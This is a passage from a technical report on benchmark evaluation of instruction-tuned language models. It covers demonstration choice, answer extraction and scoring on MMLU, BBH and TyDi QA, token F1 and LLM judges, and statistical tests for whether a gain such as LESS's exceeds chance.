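The choice can matter much more for other models and tasks. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a score of 76.4 for Llama-2-13B-Chat without demonstrations. With demonstrations, the average is between 46 and 60, depending on the experimental condition, and the reported spread is as high as 12.7 points. This spread presumably comes from drawing different examples, since it is zero without demonstrations.

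The order of the examples can also matter. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, but Cheng and colleagues point out that most such research used older and weaker models. The findings may still apply to Llama-2-7B, which researchers continue to use for data selection.

MMLU and BBH come with fixed demonstrations in a fixed order, so two models tested with the official files receive the same ones, but those demonstrations could still suit one model better. The evaluator can test this with other examples. MMLU's validation set has about 27 questions per subject (own calculation), and TyDi QA's training file has thousands of questions for most languages. BBH has no spare questions, but its three demonstrations can be put in six different orders.

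### Do strong models still need examples?

Few-shot examples often don't help recent models that already follow instructions well. Cheng and colleagues found that part of the apparent benefit on GSM8K came from a scoring fault. They prompted models to put the answer in a box, but common evaluation programs scored the last number in the reply. Examples led models to end with the answer, so the programs marked more correct replies as correct. When the researchers scored the boxed number instead, the 0-shot prompt beat the few-shot prompts.

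With the same corrected scoring, however, demonstrations clearly improved the accuracy of Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B. Cheng and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions, so the gain was not limited to base models. A 0-shot test may therefore understate what Llama-2-7B can do.

More examples don't reliably help strong models with other tasks either. In *M³P-R1* (2026), where models write code that plans a robot's movements, going from one example to two or four gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash small or inconsistent gains. FewMMBench likewise found no consistent benefit from eight examples over four.

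Examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length before answering. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five such models, using examples with worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. The examples for each question were the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, one example lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and three lowered it by 4 to 8.

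The models often copied steps from a demonstration that looked similar but needed a different solution. In one case, a demonstration split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The model did the same in a problem about divisibility by 22, where that step was wrong. Choosing the most similar problems as demonstrations probably made copying more likely, so BBH's fixed demonstrations might hurt performance less. Removing the demonstrations after the model wrote its reasoning but before it answered recovered part of the lost performance.

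*Absurd World* (2026) found that adding examples to the prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's accuracy on reasoning problems set in altered versions of the real world. The model solved all of the problems without examples and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek evaluates its reasoning models without demonstrations because examples can lower performance, and OpenAI advises against using chain-of-thought prompts with its own reasoning models.

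Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested seven reasoning models on six mathematics benchmarks and found that chain-of-thought prompts, with or without examples, improved accuracy in 72% of cases. A single example worked best. With five examples, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 10.0 to 43.3 on AIME 2024.

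This result is hard to accept as a general rule because of the starting scores. Without any prompt for reasoning, the smallest model in that study scored 5.7 on GSM8K, far below the 37.0 of a Llama-2-7B model trained on the Tülu mixture. The 32-billion-parameter model reconsidered its work about 414 times per AIME question without examples and fewer than three times with them. Without examples, the models may therefore often have kept repeating themselves or never reached a usable answer. Ge and colleagues show that examples can stop this behaviour, but not that they improve the reasoning of a model that already finishes its answers.

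Demonstrations remain useful when they contain information that the question leaves out. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to infer the structure of a graph from a sequence of its points and predict the point two steps to the right. Every model improved when given demonstrations, though the gains levelled off as the number rose to 32. MMLU questions don't leave out such information, so a model that can handle multiple choice doesn't need demonstrations to answer them.

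### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether changing a prompt's wording really changes models' answers or only how programs score them. It covered seven models and six benchmarks, which did not include TyDi QA, MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates, which varied the wording of the instruction and whether the options were lettered or numbered. The researchers scored the replies by the usual rules, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each answer matched the reference.

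On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the 12 templates when the program compared the probabilities of the options. The standard deviation was 0.28 with this method and 0.005 when the judge read the model's written replies instead.

The researchers also checked whether the models ranked in the same order under every template. A rank correlation of 1 means the order never changed. The table gives the average correlation over all pairs of templates, and both columns of each row cover the same models.

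| Benchmark | Usual rules | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Scoring accounts for much of the instability. For MATH, the usual program already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and the judge adds almost nothing. But on GPQA Diamond, the order of the four open models remained unstable even with the judge. The paper's main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, which isn't comparable with 0.15 because it includes three commercial models that the usual rules did not cover.

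Individual answers also change more than the averages show, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Human annotators checked the replies to all 12 templates for 50 questions per benchmark. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right.

Changing a prompt's wording can shift a model's MMLU score without changing what the model knows, because the standard MMLU program compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The same can happen on TyDi QA, whose token F1 resembles the word-overlap score that Hua and colleagues used for NarrativeQA. Better answer extraction may therefore help more than searching for the perfect prompt.

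### A procedure

The runs in this table cover the choices most likely to reverse a result. The main runs are the ones to compare with published scores.

| Benchmark | Main run | Second run | Other demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5-shot | 0-shot | Five validation questions per subject |
| BBH | 3-shot, chain of thought | 3-shot, direct | The same three in another order |
| TyDi QA | 1-shot | 0-shot | Another training example in the same language |

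For a model trained to reason at length, the main run should be 0-shot, with an instruction that specifies the answer format. A second run should use the usual number of examples.

1. Before training, write down the main run for each benchmark, the exact text of the prompts and the rule for prompts that are too long. Look for faults in the prompts on questions outside the test set.
2. Put every model through both runs, including the base model and the model trained on random data. A second run for the new method alone can't show whether its advantage holds.
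3. Test tuned models in the chat template from their training and the base model with the plain prompt. Then test the tuned models once with the plain prompt too, to see how much the template contributes.
4. Repeat the main run with the other demonstrations and with one reworded instruction. MMLU is cheap to repeat because the program needs only one token per question. For BBH with chain of thought, a fixed sample of each task is enough to reveal a large effect.
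5. Publish the prompts, the shot counts and the number of questions for which the program dropped demonstrations. If the demonstrations also served as validation data, state that as well.

The report should give the difference between the models' scores in each setting. A template changes this difference only if it affects one model's score more than the other's. If the results conflict across settings, the evaluator should report both rather than average them or choose the better one afterwards. For the 13B Open Assistant model, the MMLU entry would be "+1.0 at 0-shot, −9.7 at 5-shot".

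## Extracting and scoring the answers

A benchmark score depends on how a program extracts the model's answer and compares it with the reference. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports scores from 54.6% to 90.4% for the same outputs under three extraction rules.

### Reading an MMLU answer

An evaluator can read a multiple-choice answer in two main ways. The first is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer letters, as the standard MMLU program does. This takes little compute and always yields an answer. The second is to let the model write a reply and search the text for a letter. The reply is closer to what a user sees, but the search can fail.

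In 2023, LLaMA 65B scored much lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in the LLaMA paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for scoring MMLU. The original program compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM's program takes the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so a model gets no point if that token is "Zygote" instead of the correct letter. The third, an early version of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, compares the probabilities of whole answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

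| Model | Original | HELM | Early harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B scores 7.8 points below LLaMA 65B with the original program and 3.9 points above it with the early harness. Small differences between the prompts probably also affected the scores. HELM's rule is stricter than the original one, so Falcon 40B should not have scored higher under HELM's rule if the prompts were identical. The harness now uses the original method.

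These were base models. For instruction-tuned models, which may not start a reply with a letter, the two readings can differ widely. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives these 0-shot MMLU scores:

| Model | Letter probabilities | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

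Gemma ranks last when scored by letter probabilities and second when scored by written answers. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the two methods question by question. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the methods disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, even though the prompt asked for a single letter. For the Mistral model, they disagreed on 10.2%. Refusals can push the written score below the probability score. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every question in the moral scenarios subject, where comparing probabilities would still have produced an answer.

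A reply can also start with a letter that isn't the answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C". The paper proposes writing the opening words of the reply for the model, much like putting "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn.

Letter scoring sometimes fails completely. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-14B scored 75.8% on 1,000 MMLU questions with the plain 5-shot prompt and letter probabilities, but close to chance when the prompt and scoring method were incompatible. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes Cloe, a compressed model that answered A to 13,852 of the 14,042 MMLU questions. Its resulting score of 23.0% looked like a catastrophic loss of knowledge. Counting how often a model chooses each letter takes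 a minute and would expose most failures of this kind.

Searching the text for an answer can also fail. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a search pattern found no answer in 0.1% of MMLU replies from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 94.1% of those from the smallest EuroLLM model. It found none in 9.0% of replies from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 21.8% of those from the 3-billion-parameter one, so a comparison of the two would understate the benefit of size.

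Evaluators also differ in how they treat unreadable replies. *ABCD* (2026) tries four patterns in turn on MMLU-Pro and picks a random option if all fail. On MMLU, with four options, random picks would give the larger Llama model about 5 points more than marking its unreadable replies wrong (own calculation).

Looser patterns find more answers but make more mistakes. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) lists a strict pattern that requires a phrase such as "The answer is" and a flexible one that accepts any of the four letters in brackets. The flexible pattern could pick up an option that the model mentions only to reject it. A trained extractor can be much more accurate than string matching. In *My Answer is C*, string matching identified the chosen option in 55% of replies to opinion questions, compared with 99% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 samples. But Molfese,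 Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, warn that models used as extractors sometimes accept invalid answers.

### The OLMES standard

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, propose a fixed procedure for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. It specifies the prompt, the five demonstrations and the macro-average over subjects. The evaluator scores each model both with lettered options and in cloze format, then keeps the better result. For MMLU, the cloze score of an option is

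ln P(option text | question) ÷ number of characters in the option

and the highest score wins. Without the division, longer options would usually lose, because every extra token lowers the probability.

The two formats suit models at different stages. OLMo-7B-0424's MMLU score with lettered options stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already rising. Later the lettered format became the better measure. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Llama-3-70B scores 93.7 with letters and 69.0 in cloze format.

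*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows the same rule. The rule helps when measuring the effect of instruction tuning on a weak base model, because otherwise the tuned model could gain many points just by learning to answer with letters. But Gu and colleagues designed OLMES for base models and left extracting written answers to future work. Evaluators of tuned models should therefore report letter probabilities for comparison with older papers, the score from written answers, and the share of replies the program couldn't parse.

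### The BBH rule and the SuperNI models

For BBH with chain of thought, Wang and colleagues take the first word after "So the answer is". If the phrase is missing, they take the whole response. They then check for an exact match.

If the right answer is "False", a reply gets the point if it ends with "So the answer is False" or consists only of "False". "Therefore the expression is False" gets no point, because the program compares the whole sentence with the reference. A model that reaches the 512-token limit while still reasoning correctly also gets no point.

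Taken literally, the rule would also mark every correct answer in word sorting wrong, because the reference is a list of words. The released code may keep more than one word, so anyone who reimplements the rule should check the code first.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B base model | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| LLaMA 7B + SuperNI | 37.4 | 3.3 |
| LLaMA 13B base model | 37.1 | 39.3 |
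| LLaMA 13B + SuperNI | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B base model | 0.0 | 28.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B + Tülu mixture | 31.7 | 29.2 |

Scores of 3.3, 4.5 and 9.4 are far below the roughly 27 that random guessing would get on BBH, so poor reasoning alone can't explain them. Even if the 7B SuperNI model did no better than guessing when its answer was readable, about 88% of its chain-of-thought replies must have been unreadable (own calculation).

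The model can't have given answers without reasoning either, because the fallback to the whole response would have credited them and the score would have been near 37. It more likely wrote a sentence or the start of an argument and then stopped, since SuperNI's responses average only 39 tokens. This is a guess, because Wang and colleagues don't show the replies.

The 13B SuperNI model fails with direct answering too, although SuperNI training raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.7. Someone who saw only the direct-answering scores of the two SuperNI models might conclude that larger models reason worse.

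Format failures can also exaggerate the gains from training. The Tülu mixture appears to raise Pythia's direct-answer score by 31.7 points, but it raises the chain-of-thought score by only 1.1 points. The base model scored 0.0 on direct answers because of a format failure, and both of the tuned model's scores are close to chance.

### Telling a format failure from a reasoning failure

Most of the necessary checks need only the saved outputs.

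1. For each task, count the replies with a readable answer and those that reached the token limit. Compare the score with the guessing level.
2. Score the same outputs with a looser rule, such as the last valid option in the reply. A large jump points to the format.
3. Where the answer is missing, add "So the answer is" to the model's own reasoning and let it continue. If it now gives the right answer, the reasoning was probably sound. If it gives a wrong one, the format wasn't the only problem.
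4. Read about 50 replies that the program marked wrong, for the base model as well as the tuned ones.

Accuracy on the readable replies alone can overstate the performance of a model that finishes the easy questions and runs out of space on the hard ones. It is safer to report the ordinary score together with the share of unreadable replies. If a model scores 40 and 15% of its replies are unreadable, reading them properly could raise the score to as much as 55.

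A missing answer is a fault if other software has to read the output, but it is weak evidence that training damaged the model's reasoning.

### Token F1

TyDi QA's gold passage task has no options to choose from, so the program compares words. The usual SQuAD program puts both answers in lower case, removes punctuation and the English articles, and splits the text at spaces. It then counts the shared words and combines precision (their share of the model's answer) with recall (their share of the reference):

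F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is who compiled the Finnish epic the Kalevala, and the reference answer is "Elias Lönnrot". A model replies, "Elias Lönnrot compiled it from folk poems that he collected in Karelia." The reply contains both reference words, so recall is 1, but only two of its 12 words match, so precision is 1/6. F1 is 2 × 1/6 × 1 ÷ (1/6 + 1) = 0.29. A model that wrongly answered "Elias Canetti" would score 0.5, because one of its two words matches, making precision and recall both 1/2.

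The prompt can therefore change F1 a great deal by changing the length of the answers. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini with three answering prompts on questions about long conversations. F1 ranged from 18.7 to 52.9 and was highest with the prompt that asked for terse answers. F1 can also differ between implementations. The paper gives an F1 of 0.40 for "The country is Sweden" when the reference is "Sweden", but the SQuAD program drops "the" and would give 0.50 (own calculation).

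### Did the ShareGPT model forget its languages?

On TyDi QA, the 65B LLaMA base model scored 56.8, the version fine-tuned on ShareGPT scored 31.6, and ChatGPT scored 51.9. Fine-tuning on many other datasets also lowered the score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the style and quality of the data caused the drop, and that training on data with little multilingual text probably made the models lose some of their multilingual ability.

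Long answers could produce the same drop. With a two-word reference, adding three words to a perfect answer lowers its F1 from 1 to 0.57. If every answer's score fell by the same proportion, the base model's 56.8 would drop to about 32 even though it understood the questions just as well (own calculation).

The 13B results suggest that the length of the training responses affects TyDi QA scores. Models trained on the three datasets with the longest responses (ShareGPT, Open Assistant and GPT4-Alpaca) average 29.1, compared with 41.9 for models trained on the other nine. Across all 12 datasets, the rank correlation between response length and score is −0.61 (own calculations).

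Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca come closest to a controlled comparison, because they have the same prompts but responses from different models. The GPT-4 responses are two and a half times as long, and training on them gives a score of 23.5, compared with 31.1 for Alpaca. The Open Assistant result is also hard to explain by forgetting, because the dataset contains conversations in many languages, yet training on it lowered the score from 43.2 to 33.4.

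ChatGPT's scores suggest the same conclusion. Without the passage, it scored 20.0, compared with 18.1 for the 65B base model, but with the passage it scored lower than the base model. It would be odd if ChatGPT recalled more facts in these languages but was worse at finding an answer in a paragraph.

Response length doesn't fully explain the differences in score. Baize's responses average 53 tokens, about the same as those in the CoT dataset of written reasoning, but the model trained on Baize scored 33.6 and the one trained on CoT scored 47.8. Forgetting may account for part of the gap, or the Baize model may have learned to answer in full sentences.

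A model may also understand a Finnish question but answer it in English. It then scores zero unless the answer contains a number or a name spelled the same in both languages. The table shows how a tuned model should compare with its base model under each explanation.

| Measurement | Forgotten languages | Long answers | Answers in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on the English questions | Little change | Falls | Little change |
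| Token recall in other languages | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| Share of answers in the question's language | Little change | Little change | Falls |
| F1 after an instruction to copy the shortest answer from the passage | Stays low | Recovers | Recovers |

The published averages don't include these measurements. Longer answers probably caused much of the ShareGPT drop, so the result shouldn't count as proof that the model lost its ability to work in other languages.

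### Scripts and word endings

Word matching works best in English, where nouns have few forms. Evaluators who add Thai or Japanese, which the gold passage task leaves out, need a word segmenter or a character-based score. Otherwise a whole sentence may count as one word, and a correct answer with a few extra characters can then score 0.

In languages with many word endings, a correct answer can fail to match the reference even when spaces separate the words. A Finnish passage may contain "Helsingissä" ("in Helsinki"), which becomes the reference answer. A model that correctly replies "Helsinki" then scores 0 because the forms differ. Korean attaches particles to nouns, so a reference without the particle won't match an answer that includes it. This gives models that copy from the passage an advantage over models that rephrase, and more so in Finnish than in English.

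The clean-up rules were written for English as well. The usual program removes "the" but not the Arabic article, which is joined to the noun. It also removes only the punctuation marks common in English, so a Bengali full stop can stay attached to the last word and turn a correct one-word answer into a 0. Evaluators can fix this by removing punctuation in all scripts, but they should also report the unmodified score for comparison with earlier papers. (The original minimal answer task avoids word boundaries by comparing byte positions.)

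### Better measures and how well they agree with people

Token recall ignores extra words. Containment is stricter and gives a point only if the whole reference appears in the reply. A third option is to show another model the question, the reference and the reply, and ask whether the reply is correct.

Two studies compared such measures with human judgments. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) used 1,200 answers from four models, and *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,288 answers from eight. The table gives the correlations with the human judgments. The studies calculated these differently, so they should be compared only within a column.

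| Measure | 2023 study | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Token F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Containment | 0.53 | not tested |
| Token recall | 0.60 | not tested |
| Weaker judge | 0.61 (GPT-3.5) | 0.65 (Mistral 7B) |
| Stronger judge | 0.67 (GPT-4) | 0.85 (Qwen 2.5 72B) |

In the 2023 study, half of the answers that people judged correct had an F1 of 0.33 or less. The choice of measure also changed the ranking. On a dataset of questions from Google users, a small model trained on that dataset scored higher than Llama-2-7B-Chat on F1 (53.9 to 9.8) but lower on recall (54.5 to 59.3).

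*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) supports recall with a larger set of 171,228 answers, but compares recall with a model's verdicts instead of people's. As answers grew longer, exact match and F1 gradually fell while recall held steady.

On TyDi QA, a model can get full marks for both recall and containment by copying out the whole passage, because the passage always contains the answer. Evaluators should therefore report the average answer length next to recall. Neither recall nor containment counts "Helsinki" and its inflected Finnish form "Helsingissä" ("in Helsinki") as a match.

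A judge can handle rephrased answers and different word endings, but it also makes mistakes. GPT-4 accepted 89% of the answers that people judged correct and 13% of those they judged wrong. At these rates, a true difference of 10 points between two models would shrink to 7.6 (own calculation). Ho and colleagues found that their judge was reliable on numbers but weaker on job titles. It showed no preference for answers from its own model family, and it worked at least as well without the passage.

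Both studies used English data, so they provide little evidence of how well a judge marks Telugu or Kiswahili. The models in Ho and colleagues' study also answered without demonstrations, which probably made their answers longer and the word-matching scores worse than they would be in a 1-shot TyDi QA run.

Hand-checking is the best way to find out whether a judge works in a particular language, though people disagree too. Pairs of annotators in the 2023 study gave the same verdict on 92% of answers. Ho and colleagues discarded 39 of their 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was wrong.

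For TyDi QA, a speaker of each language could mark 30 answers from each model without knowing which model produced them. The sample should include both high-F1 and low-F1 answers, because checking only the low-scoring ones would miss wrong answers that got credit. Thirty answers are too few to measure a small difference between models, but enough to notice that one of them keeps answering in English.

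## Deciding whether a difference is larger than chance

Even with identical prompts and accurate marking, one model can beat another because the test happened to contain questions that suited it. Xia and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 41.5 on a BBH test of 920 questions after training on the 5% of their data that LESS selected, and 38.9 after training on a random 5%. To judge whether this 2.6-point gain is evidence for LESS, we need the standard error (SE), which measures how much such scores vary by chance.

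### The formulas

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points. With 400 questions, the standard error is 2.5 points, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it.

Token F1 gives partial credit, so for TyDi QA the standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n. The first formula gives an upper limit on this standard error.

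In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives these formulas by assuming that the questions are a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. This assumption is false for MMLU, because students collected its questions from whatever sources they could find. But using a score to predict performance on other questions requires some assumption of this kind.

For the difference between models A and B, the simplest formula is the unpaired one:

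SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²)

It is the right formula when the models answered different questions. When they answered the same ones, it usually overstates the error, because a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison takes the score difference on each question and divides the standard deviation of those differences by √n. The same result follows from the correlation r between the two models' question scores:

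SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Pairing costs nothing if the evaluator has saved the outputs. Readers of a paper usually can't do it, because papers publish only averages.

A macro-average over K subjects, tasks or languages needs one more step:

SE(macro) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²) ÷ K

The formula also works for differences, with the standard error of each group's difference in place of the standard error of its score. Small groups contribute most of the error. For example, if a model gets 50% on both a subject with 100 questions and one with 1,000, the standard errors are 5.0 and 1.6 points. The macro-average then has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 1.5 for the average over all 1,100 questions (own calculation).

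### Questions, answers and training runs

The choice of questions, random sampling of the answers, and the training run can each change a score even when the method stays the same.

The second exists because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a question's score into the variance between questions and the average variance within a question. In his example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, or 1/4 in total. Asking each question four times and averaging the scores cuts the total to 1/8. More repeats can't bring it below 1/12, because they reuse the same questions.

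At a temperature of zero, the setting that makes answers least random, the model always gives its most probable answer, so every rerun produces the same score. But this doesn't necessarily reduce the total variance. In a true-or-false version of Miller's example, questions that the model got right 60% of the time become always right, and those it got right 40% of the time become always wrong. The variance between questions triples to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than before, and averaging over reruns no longer helps. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself, from 67% to 75% in another of Miller's examples.

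The standard MMLU program has no sampling noise because it reads the probabilities of the answer letters. BBH and TyDi QA have sampling noise whenever the program samples the answers.

On small tests this noise can be very large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, two of which have only 30 and 40 questions, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. Independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points (own calculation), so the highest figures may be ranges rather than standard deviations. But even 5 points is more than the gain reported for most methods.

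To measure how much the training run affects scores, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed for their starting weights. The table compares the standard deviation across seeds with the standard error due to the questions, calculated here by dividing the published half-width of the 95% interval by 1.96.

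| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, lettered options | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.03 |

Madaan and colleagues write that seed variation is generally well below the 95% interval, but they are comparing one standard deviation with almost two standard errors. When one standard deviation is compared with one standard error, the seed caused more variation than the sample of questions on full BBH and on MMLU with letters. Adding questions would not have reduced the variation from the seed.

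Fine-tuning runs that share a base model should usually differ less than models that started from different random weights. In the main LESS results, the standard deviation over three runs ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

A small spread between seeds doesn't prove that a benchmark measures anything well. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) compares eight training seeds of a 410-million-parameter model and finds unusually little variation on MMLU, where the model performed close to chance and its answers hardly changed from one seed to the next.

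### Is 2.6 points on BBH more than chance?

The BBH scores of 41.5 and 38.9 each have a standard error of 1.6 points on 920 questions:

√(0.415 × 0.585 ÷ 920) = 0.016

The unpaired difference has a standard error of √(1.62² + 1.61²) = 2.3 points. The gain of 2.6 points is only 1.1 times that error, and the usual convention requires at least 1.96 times to treat a difference as larger than chance.

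A paired comparison needs the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions, which can't be calculated from the published averages. A value of 0.5 is a reasonable starting point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. The standard error of the difference is then 1.6 points, and the gain is 1.6 times that, which is still within the range expected by chance.

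The table repeats the calculation for the other two benchmarks. All its figures except the scores and gains were calculated for this report. The MMLU calculation uses the sizes of the 57 subjects and assumes a score of about 50% in each. The TyDi QA calculation assumes 200 questions in each of eight languages and 113 in Bengali.

| | BBH | MMLU | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 38.9 | 46.5 | 52.7 |
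| LESS 5% | 41.5 | 50.2 | 56.2 |
| Gain | 2.6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Test questions | 920 | 14,042 | 1,713 |
| SE of each score | 1.6 | 0.5 | at most 1.2 |
| SE of the gain, unpaired | 2.3 | 0.7 | at most 1.7 |
| SE of the gain, r = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | at most 1.2 |
| 95% interval, r = 0.5 | −0.6 to 5.8 | 2.7 to 4.7 | 1.1 to 5.9 |

The MMLU gain is far larger than chance would produce under either formula. The TyDi QA gain is twice its standard error in the worst case, and the ratio is probably higher, because partial credit makes F1 scores vary less than right-or-wrong scores. If the F1 scores have a standard deviation of 40 points across questions, the paired standard error falls to about 1.0 point.

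The 920 BBH questions were too few to tell whether the method improves reasoning. The result doesn't show that the method fails, since the interval also includes gains of over 5 points. If the same 2.6-point gain had appeared on all 6,511 questions, the paired standard error would have been about 0.65 points, a quarter of the gain (own calculation).

With the saved answers, an evaluator could replace the assumed correlation by counting disagreements. McNemar's test ignores every question that both models got right or both got wrong. If only the first model is right on b questions and only the second on c, the test calculates

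(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and calls the difference significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. Suppose the two models disagreed on 184 of the 920 questions (20%), with LESS right on 104 of them and the random baseline on 80. The gain is 24 questions, or 2.6 points, and the statistic is 24² ÷ 184 = 3.1. That falls short of the threshold, even though 20% is less disagreement than a correlation of 0.5 implies (about 24%).

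### Why three seeds do not settle it

Xia and colleagues ran each method three times and report standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5 for the two BBH scores. From these figures alone, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(0.6² ÷ 3 + 0.5² ÷ 3) = 0.45 points. The gain of 2.6 points is almost six times that, so it looks much larger than chance would produce (own calculation).

But all the runs answered the same 920 questions. If those questions happen to suit the data that LESS selects, all three LESS runs benefit and the spread stays small. Wang gives an example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Every rerun would give the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard error of 5 points.

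The three runs don't capture all the training noise, because they used different subsets of the training data but the same optimisation seed. Three values also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If run scores follow a normal distribution, a measured standard deviation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.8 (own calculation).

If the reported spreads are accurate, averaging three runs removes two-thirds of the run-to-run variance but lowers the paired error only from 1.6 to 1.5 points. The gain would then reach the usual threshold only if the correlation between single runs of the two methods were above about 0.6 (own calculations). That is possible, since both methods start from the same base model and draw their training data from the same pool. The saved answers would be enough to determine whether the gain reaches the threshold.

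Researchers disagree about which noise should count when comparing training data. Madaan and colleagues favor the spread across seeds because they consider it closer to what such a comparison needs and it allows finer decisions. Wang objects that it leaves out the noise due to the questions. This matters less when two models are so alike that they find the same questions hard, because comparing them question by question then removes most of that noise. In one of Wang's examples, two models started from the same checkpoint, and the noise due to the questions was only about a sixth of the noise due to the answers. This may not hold for other pairs of models, and checking requires question-level results.

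A paired test on two single runs can show that one trained model is better than another without showing that the training method is better. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google users, more pairs differed significantly than expected by chance, so the seed alone had made some models better than others. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fewer did. A claim about a training method therefore needs several runs as well as a paired comparison over questions.

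An evaluator can check the whole procedure with a null test, which compares a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) draws two independent samples of answers from the same model and checks that the measured difference is close to zero. For data selection, a good equivalent is to compare models trained on different random samples of the data. If the scores of two such models differ by at least 2.6 points about half the time, a 2.6-point gain from a selection method is not evidence that it works better than random selection.

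### How large a gain can a test detect?

Power is the probability that a test finds a significant difference when there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a paired comparison on right-or-wrong questions, the smallest gain that reaches this level is roughly

2.8 × √(d ÷ n)

where d is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% power. With d = 20%, the results are as follows (own calculations).

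| Test | Questions | Smallest gain with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One BBH task in the LESS test set | 40 | about 20 points |
| MMLU abstract algebra | 100 | 12.5 points |
| BBH in the LESS test set | 920 | 4.1 points |
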